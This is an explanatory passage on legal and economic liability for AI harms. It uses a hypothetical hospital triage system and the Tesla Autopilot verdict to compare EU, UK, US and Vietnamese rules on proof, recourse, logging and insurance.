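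The case for strict liability is therefore strongest where the danger is large, the victims are outsiders and only the developer can see what went wrong. For the hospital's triage system, it is better to hold the vendor strictly liable for defects and the hospital liable only if it is at fault in how it uses the system. Nobody would then have to pay for accidents that happen without a defect or fault.

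### A jury divides control between a driver and Tesla

The best-known verdict on shared control concerns a car crash. This account follows 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news article relaying a report by the American outlet Electrek. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Florida with Autopilot, the car's driver-assistance system, switched on. He bent down to pick up his phone, and the car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

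McGee could steer and brake, and he had a duty to watch the road. He also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and Tesla argued that no car could have prevented the crash under those conditions. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla controlled things McGee couldn't change. Tesla had decided which roads Autopilot would work on, how the car checked that drivers were paying attention, and how to describe the system to buyers. Autopilot had operated on a road Tesla hadn't designed it for.

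In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had settled with the plaintiffs separately. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensatory damages was about $43 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, bringing the company's total to about $243 million.

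The trial judge let the verdict stand, and Tesla appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported the appeal. They asked the court to set the verdict aside or at least cap punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, which they consider the maximum under Florida law. They also argued that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation. If the cap applies to Tesla's share, punitive damages would fall to about $129 million and the total to about $172 million. A bill to restrict the liability of companies that make such driving systems had failed in a Florida Senate committee in March.

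The result contrasts with the Uber case in Arizona, where only the safety operator faced criminal charges. A civil jury can divide responsibility by percentage, so it could hold the distracted driver mainly responsible and still hold the company partly liable for what it had failed to prevent. A triage vendor is in a comparable position if it knows that its ranking is unreliable for children but leaves off a setting that would block the ranking for them. The vendor has then made a decision about control, even though a nurse is using the system.

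European law would treat the shares differently. If Autopilot had been defective under the new Directive and had contributed to the death, Tesla would have owed the family full compensation despite the driver's fault, and would then have had to seek the driver's share from the driver. The punitive damages would have been very unlikely, because compensation under the Directive covers losses.

### One injury under each rule

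Suppose the patient with the torn aorta survives but suffers lasting damage, with a loss of €300,000. The table shows who has to pay the patient in three versions of the accident. In the first, everyone took care and the system performed as well as people were entitled to expect. In the second, the vendor's weekend update was defective, although the vendor had tested it with reasonable care. In the third, the system had no defect, but the hospital had removed the second nurse against the instructions, and this caused the delay.

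| Rule | Careful accident | Defective update | Missing nurse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability alone | Nobody | Nobody | Hospital |
| EU Directive alone | Nobody | Vendor | Nobody |
| EU Directive with national fault rules | Nobody | Vendor | Hospital |
| Vietnam, Article 29 | Hospital | Hospital | Hospital |
| European Parliament's 2020 proposal | Hospital or vendor | Hospital or vendor | Hospital or vendor |

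A European patient can use the Directive and national fault rules together, because the Directive leaves other claims intact. In the second version, the model's developer would be liable alongside the vendor if the defect came from its model. The €2 million limit in the Parliament's proposal would not have affected this case.

Suppose the update was defective and the second nurse was missing too. A jury like the one in Miami might assign 33% of the responsibility to the vendor and 67% to the hospital, or €99,000 and €201,000. In Florida, each generally pays only its own share, so if the hospital had no money, the patient would receive €99,000. Under the Directive, the patient could claim the full €300,000 from the vendor, which would then have to try to recover part of it from the hospital.

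The rules also lead to different decisions before anyone is hurt. Under fault liability, the hospital has good reason to keep the second nurse, but the vendor gains little from testing beyond what a court would consider reasonable. The Directive gives the vendor a reason to test further, because a careful test that misses a defect doesn't protect it. In Vietnam, the hospital has to weigh the whole expected cost, €30,000 a year with a 10% annual risk, when deciding whether to use the system. It should get the vendor to agree to reimburse it for errors in the ranking before signing the purchase contract.

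The least satisfactory case in Europe is an accident that happens despite proper care, because the patient bears the full €300,000 unless another scheme covers it. The Directive allows countries to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't get money from anyone liable, but only for damage caused by defective products. Some countries have broader schemes for medical injuries. New Zealand compensates many treatment injuries regardless of fault, and in return mostly bars patients from suing for compensation. Sweden's patient insurance covers avoidable injuries even if nobody was negligent. A scheme like New Zealand's can pay the patient within months instead of years. But if the money comes from a general fund and the hospital's contribution never changes, the hospital saves no money on compensation by adding a second nurse to the evening shift, even if that prevents injuries.

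## Proving a claim, recovering the money and insuring the risk

Suppose again that the patient with the torn aorta survives with a loss of €300,000. To recover that money, the patient must prove the claim, and the losing party must be able to pay. The hospital faces the same two problems if it has to compensate the patient and then wants the vendor to reimburse it.

### What the patient has to prove

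To win under fault liability, the patient has to prove carelessness and a causal link, but may know only that they waited 75 minutes. They didn't see the ranking, and perhaps nobody told them that software had produced one.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of British MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026. The report identifies two threats to the right to an effective remedy. AI systems are opaque, so it isn't clear why they produce a result, and people often don't know that an AI system has affected them. The committee also found that the law is patchy and confused and that nobody coordinates the many regulators, which leaves some injured people without redress.

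*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights wants a law requiring organisations to disclose when they use AI with significant effects on people and to explain what they use it for. In an emergency department, this disclosure could be one line on the form patients get at the desk. It would tell them what to ask about, but not why they were fourteenth in the queue. The committee also wants a single regulator to receive people's concerns, according to the UK Parliament's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026). The government had two months to reply, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* notes that the deadline passed without any commitments.

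The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce is more optimistic about existing law. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) explains that the taskforce accepts that opacity can make a cause hard to establish, but considers the difficulty no worse than in cases without AI. Courts would usually ask whether the injury would have happened without the failure, and experts could help by changing the input and running the system again. Where that test is impractical, courts could use exceptions they have already developed. In *Fairchild*, several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and nobody could show which exposure had caused the cancer. The House of Lords accepted proof that an employer had materially increased the risk.

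The taskforce and the committee can both be right, because the taskforce is assessing the rules a court would apply and the committee is asking whether people can get a case to court. Access is the more urgent problem for the patient, because an expert can rerun the ranking only if somebody has kept the version that produced it and lets the expert use it.

The patient also has to show what difference earlier treatment would have made, and even a complete explanation of the AI model wouldn't establish that. A torn aorta often does terrible damage even when doctors act at once. If earlier surgery would have prevented the injury in only 40% of such cases, an English court would normally award nothing, because the patient has to show that earlier treatment would probably have helped. French courts can compensate for a lost chance of recovery, which here might mean 40% of €300,000, or €120,000.

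### How European law shifts the burden

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) helps patients who claim that a product was defective. Articles 9 and 10 work in this order:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The hospital record, the waiting time and a doctor's opinion that the symptoms were urgent might be enough.
2. At the patient's request, the court orders the vendor to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees them. It can also make the vendor present the evidence in an understandable form if the effort is proportionate, so the vendor can't necessarily discharge its duty by handing over a million lines of raw data.
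3. The court presumes a defect if the vendor fails to disclose the evidence. It also does so if the patient shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or that an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the injury.
4. Once the patient has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the injury if the injury is typical of such a defect. Harm from delayed treatment is typical of a ranking that puts urgent patients too low.
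5. If the patient still faces excessive difficulties despite the disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, it is enough to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes what the patient has shown to be likely.
6. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose the vendor discloses both the new version and the one it replaced, and the patient's expert runs 200 old emergency cases through each. The old version misplaces 6 and the new one 30, but nobody can say why. Under the fifth step, these figures may be enough to make a defect likely, whereas the patient might otherwise lose for lack of an explanation. If they are, the vendor has to show, for instance, that the old version would have put this patient just as low.

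This changes who pays for the investigation. If tracing the error inside the model costs €90,000 and gives the patient a 25% chance of winning €300,000, the expected recovery is €75,000, which is less than the cost, so the case isn't worth bringing. If comparing the two versions costs €15,000 and gives a 50% chance, the expected recovery is €150,000 and the case is worth bringing. A vendor can defend itself cheaply if it can explain its rankings. Otherwise it has to pay for research or for the injury, so the rule gives vendors a financial reason to build systems whose errors somebody can trace.

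The patient must still prove the injury, identify a company that is liable and pay an expert before knowing whether the case will succeed. According to the Directive's recitals, a patient has to argue that the difficulties are excessive but doesn't have to prove it or explain how the AI works. The meaning of "likely" is less settled. If courts take it to mean more than 50%, that standard will help patients most in countries where judges normally demand near certainty, and less in Ireland, where it is already the ordinary standard in civil cases.

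The larger gap concerns the hospital, because the Directive's presumptions apply to claims about defective products, and a hospital that only uses the system isn't liable under it. If the real cause was a missing nurse, the patient has to prove the hospital's fault under national law. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would have provided disclosure orders and a presumption of causation for fault claims. Benifei and Jahangir discussed the gaps left by its withdrawal and the case for a new European approach.

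A patient in England can't rely on a similar rule against the vendor either. Mills & Reeve report that, in the taskforce's view, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers only tangible products, which excludes most software. However, a hospital trust has a duty of care that it can't delegate, so it can't escape liability for a defect in a diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. The patient therefore doesn't have to work out which company to sue, but still has to show that somebody was careless.

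### The records that settle a case

Most disputes about the ranking would turn on six records.

| Record | Question it answers | Invented entry |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Was the weekend update running? | New version, installed two days earlier |
| Input | Did the system have the important facts? | "Sudden tearing back pain"; blood pressure 85/50 |
| Output | What did the system recommend? | 14th of 15 |
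| Alert | Did anyone receive a warning? | None |
| Nurse's action | Did the nurse see and accept the ranking? | Confirmed after 22 seconds |
| Times | How long did each step take? | Ranked 19:40, seen by a doctor 20:55 |

These entries point towards the vendor, because the system received the facts and still ranked the patient near the bottom. If the input had been only "back pain", the investigator would look at the form and the conversation at the desk. If an alert had appeared at 19:43 and nobody had opened it until 20:30, staffing would be the likelier cause.

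The vendor's and the hospital's clocks also have to be synchronised. If the vendor's server runs four minutes ahead of the hospital's tablets, a correction can appear to come before the ranking it corrected. The hospital should also record how many patients were waiting and how many nurses were on duty. Without those figures, "confirmed after 22 seconds" is the most damaging line in the file, and there is no record that managers left the nurse no more time than that.

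Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) advises clinicians to document why they used an AI tool, what prompt they gave it, how they applied the output to the patient and why they agreed with it. This is reasonable for a doctor using a chatbot on a difficult diagnosis, but a triage nurse with thirty seconds to make a decision doesn't have time to write all this down. The software should record everything it can automatically and ask the nurse for a reason only after an override, preferably one the nurse can give with a single tap.

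The AI Act requires some of these records, but not in detail. The European Commission's *Article 12* states that high-risk systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events over their lifetime, with traceability that suits their purpose. Article 12(3), which the data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the reference database and the people who verified a match. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a draft company guide, presents similar contents as a general minimum. A hospital that used this list as its specification could log every session and still have no record of the position the patient was given, so the hospital should put the six records in the contract.

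Article 19, as reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*, requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for the deployer. For triage, these duties start in December 2027.

Keeping logs for six months is far too short for a lawsuit. Under the product liability Directive, the patient has three years to start proceedings from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and the company liable. The right to compensation generally expires after ten years. A patient who spends a year in treatment and rehabilitation before seeing a lawyer could find that both companies have deleted the logs. The presumption for withheld evidence might not help, because the duty to disclose covers only evidence the defendant has, and the vendor could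 say that it deleted the logs lawfully.

The patient could answer that six months wasn't an appropriate period for a medical system, and the wording of Article 19 supports this. A vendor that never built the required logging is in a weaker position, because the Directive's recitals treat the lack of logging capability as a breach that can trigger the presumption of a defect. To avoid this dispute, the hospital should keep triage logs as long as the patient's medical records, as far as data protection law allows, and stop all deletion as soon as somebody reports a serious incident.

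Vietnam gives inspectors access to more evidence. Article 28(3) of its AI law, in the translation by Viet Nam News, requires organisations under inspection to provide technical dossiers, trace logs, training data and other information needed to identify the cause of an incident or determine responsibility. Laws on secrets, personal data and intellectual property still apply. The duty is owed to the state, so the article doesn't help a patient whose case inspectors don't take up. When they do inspect, the law requires their conclusions to be published, and the patient could use these in court.

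### Getting the money back from the vendor

Once the hospital has paid, it will try to recover the money through its contract with the vendor. The law firm Freshfields quotes the taskforce's view that contracts will generally be the main basis for allocating liability within an AI supply chain. The two most important clauses are the indemnity, which is a promise to reimburse the other party for a specified loss, and the liability cap, which limits how much one party can owe the other.

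In Vietnam, where the deployer pays and can recover only under an agreement, these clauses decide almost everything. For an injury of €300,000, the results would be:

| Contract | Vendor repays | Hospital bears |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement on reimbursement | Nothing | €300,000 |
| Indemnity capped at one year's fee of €60,000 | €60,000 | €240,000 |
| Indemnity without a cap | €300,000 | Nothing |

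Without the clause, the hospital bears the whole expected cost of €30,000 a year. The vendor can provide the clause for less because the €2,000 software limit would halve the risk, bringing the vendor's expected cost to €17,000 (€15,000 for injuries and €2,000 for the limit). Both sides gain from an uncapped indemnity at any price between €17,000 and €30,000 a year.

The size of a cap also affects safety. Halving the risk from 10% to 5% saves the vendor, on average, 5% of what it would have to pay. If the cap is below €40,000, that saving is less than the €2,000 the limit costs, so the vendor has no financial reason to add the limit. Lawyers on both sides often treat the cap as a matter of price, so the people responsible for safety should see it before the hospital signs.

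Under Article 29(4), an intruder who breaks into the system and causes harm must pay for it, but a deployer or provider that was at fault for letting the intruder in is jointly liable. Intruders are hard to find and seldom have enough money to pay, so the contract should also state who pays if the intruder used the vendor's password.

A hospital that left out the clause is in a better position under English law. Mills & Reeve explain that a party liable under a duty it can't delegate may seek a contribution from whoever was actually at fault, under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. The vendor must also be liable to the patient for the same damage, so the hospital has to prove the vendor's carelessness just as the patient would. A contract can exclude or limit the right to a contribution.

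In the EU, a company that has paid compensation under the Directive can seek recourse from others liable under it, according to national law. A hospital that has paid for its own fault can't use this rule, but Article 5(2) allows a claim by somebody who has taken over the injured person's right by law or contract (subrogation). Where national law permits this, the hospital or its insurer could bring the patient's claim against the vendor and rely on the rules on disclosure and presumptions. A settlement with the patient should expressly transfer the right to claim.

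The vendor may have given up its right to recover money from its own suppliers. The Directive recognises an agreement by which a manufacturer waives its claim against the maker of a defective software component, if that maker was a small company when it put the component on the market. This protects a start-up that supplies a calendar module, for example. The developer of a general-purpose model is rarely that small, and a small vendor usually has to accept the developer's terms as they are. The Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and less able to prevent harm.

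### When the company at fault can't pay

A company that seeks recourse against another can recover no more than the other company's assets are worth. The risk of a shortfall is greatest for rare, large harms, because the losses may exceed those assets.

Suppose a precaution costs €1 million and cuts the chance of a €50 million harm from 10% to 5%. The harm could be an update that misplaces patients in every hospital the vendor supplies. The precaution reduces the expected harm by:

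(10% − 5%) × €50 million = €2.5 million

It is clearly worth its price. But if the vendor has assets of €5 million, that is the most it can pay, and its own expected saving is only:

(10% − 5%) × €5 million = €0.25 million

The vendor would spend €1 million to save €0.25 million, so it doesn't take the precaution. Strict liability doesn't help, because the vendor couldn't pay a €50 million claim even if the law held it liable for the full amount. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In this example, the vendor would need at least €20 million at stake for the precaution to be worth taking, since 5% of €20 million is €1 million.

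Managers may be more careful than the calculation suggests, because they want to keep their jobs and their reputations. They may also be less careful if they run a start-up that expects to run out of money within a year and so has little to lose. A hospital can ask the vendor for its accounts, a guarantee from its parent company or proof of insurance. Without any of these, the uncapped indemnity in the table could be worth less than the capped one from a rich company.

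### Compulsory insurance, funds and paying first

Compulsory insurance brings in a company that can pay. An insurer that covers the whole €50 million and sets its premium at exactly the expected loss would charge €5 million without the precaution and €2.5 million with it. The vendor would then spend €1 million on the precaution to save €2.5 million on the premium. This works only if the insurer can check that the vendor has taken the precaution, because otherwise the premium is the same either way.

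The amount of compulsory cover also matters. If the law requires only €10 million, the precaution lowers the fair premium by €0.5 million, which is again less than the precaution costs. If the law requires the full €50 million, the premium and the precaution together take €3.5 million of the vendor's €5 million, and many small vendors would leave the market. That is reasonable if their products do more harm than good, but it's a loss if the products prevent more injuries than they cause, since vendors pay for the injuries while patients get most of the benefit.

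A compensation fund can pay people when no liable company will. *The AI Liability Puzzle and a Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2021) proposes guarantee schemes for AI, modelled on those that protect the financial system and funded at least partly by the AI industry. The schemes would pay quickly where a lawsuit has little or no prospect of success, either because nobody could foresee the harm or because going to court would be too expensive or complicated. Erdélyi and Erdélyi prefer this to extending strict liability, which they think would punish innovators and merely bypass the question of what was foreseeable.

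The Directive allows such schemes for defective products, preferably without public money. But if every vendor paid the same contribution, careful vendors would subsidise careless ones. Charging more to vendors with worse records would help, but new companies have no record. A fund could also be allowed to recover its payments from a careless vendor, but it would recover nothing if the vendor had no money left.

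In Britain, by contrast, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 says that if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the injured people first, without them having to prove a defect or anybody's fault. The insurer can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. It can refuse to pay an insured person who failed to install an update they knew to be critical for safety, but it still has to pay an injured pedestrian. No private car yet has an authorised self-driving feature, so nobody knows how well insurers will recover the money.

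| Arrangement | What the injured person must show | Who has a reason to prevent harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory liability insurance | That an insured company is liable | The company, if its premium depends on its precautions | Accidents for which nobody is liable |
| Compensation fund | That the case meets the fund's conditions | Hardly anyone, if contributions are equal | Awards may be low, or the fund may run short |
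| Insurer pays first | That the machine caused the harm | The maker, if the insurer can recover from it | Disputes about causation |

Paying first would be attractive for triage because the hospital's insurer would pay the patient and then use the logs to recover the money from the vendor, and both the insurer and the vendor have lawyers and engineers. This would spare the patient a dispute about the software, but the insurer would still argue about whether an earlier operation would have helped. Causation is harder to prove here than in a road accident because an emergency patient was already ill, whereas a pedestrian was usually healthy before being hit.

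### What insurers cover in 2026

Many older policies don't mention AI and so may cover harm it causes, which the industry calls silent cover. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage* (2026) lists policies that might cover different losses, including cyber insurance for a data breach and property insurance when a failed logistics platform interrupts a business. Fenwick, another law firm, finds that insurers are now addressing AI explicitly, more often to exclude it than to include it.

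The main change came in January 2026, when the data company Verisk introduced standard exclusions for generative AI through its Insurance Services Office. Insurance Journal (2026) describes three optional clauses. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover. The second excludes only personal and advertising injury, a category that includes libel. The third excludes bodily injury and property damage from product liability cover.

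Whether the clauses apply to the ranking system depends on how they define generative AI. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the definition as a learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The hospital's product runs on a general-purpose model that can do both, so an insurer would probably refuse to pay. The vendor could argue that a position in a queue is neither content nor a response, but it would be arguing this after the accident. A simple points system with weights chosen by doctors would fall outside the definition, which is one more reason to consider using one.

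The hospital's own general policy may matter less, because such policies often leave medical treatment to separate malpractice insurance, but the hospital needs to check its malpractice policy for similar wording. The exclusion for products is a more immediate threat, because if the vendor's insurer adopts it, the vendor would have only its own assets, €5 million in the example, to keep its promise to reimburse the hospital. Insurance Journal reports that the insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any use or development of AI. It is meant for policies that include errors and omissions insurance, which software companies buy to cover faulty work.

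Nobody has reliable figures on how many insurers use these clauses. Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from discussing exclusions to implementing them. In July, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the clauses, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He defends exclusions by arguing that insurers who can't limit their exposure might refuse to insure a customer at all. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who represents companies in insurance disputes, expects rapid adoption, but thinks some insurers will cover AI for a higher premium because broad exclusions would drive customers away.

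The hospital should therefore ask for written confirmation that its own insurance and the vendor's both cover injuries caused by this system, including the amounts and expiry dates. It should ask again at every renewal, since an insurer can add an exclusion partway through a five-year contract with the vendor. That contract can allow termination if cover is lost.

### Whether insurance makes people more careful

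Insurance can also weaken control, because an insured company bears less of the harm it causes. Economists call this moral hazard, and there is evidence of it among drivers. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied American states from 1970 to 1998 and concluded in 2004 that wider car insurance led to more traffic deaths. They also estimated that no-fault laws, which reduce drivers' liability for accidents, raised deaths by about 6%.

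The result can be different when the insurer monitors behaviour. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer that offered discounts to drivers who let a device record how they drove. Drivers became about 30% safer while the device monitored them. They could also get a lower future premium, so they had a financial reason to drive safely.

No comparable study yet shows that insurance improves human control of AI. An insurer that excludes AI from its cover has no reason to inspect it. An insurer that did cover the triage system could ask what share of planted errors the nurses catch, how long a correction takes at the evening peak and when staff last held a drill with paper forms, and set the premium accordingly.

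An insurer would have to check what organisations report about their safety measures. Since 2018, the scheme that covers negligence claims against English hospitals has refunded part of the maternity contribution to trusts that certify they have taken ten safety measures. The Shrewsbury and Telford trust received almost £1 million in the first year. An independent review later found that better care might have saved some 200 babies there over two decades.
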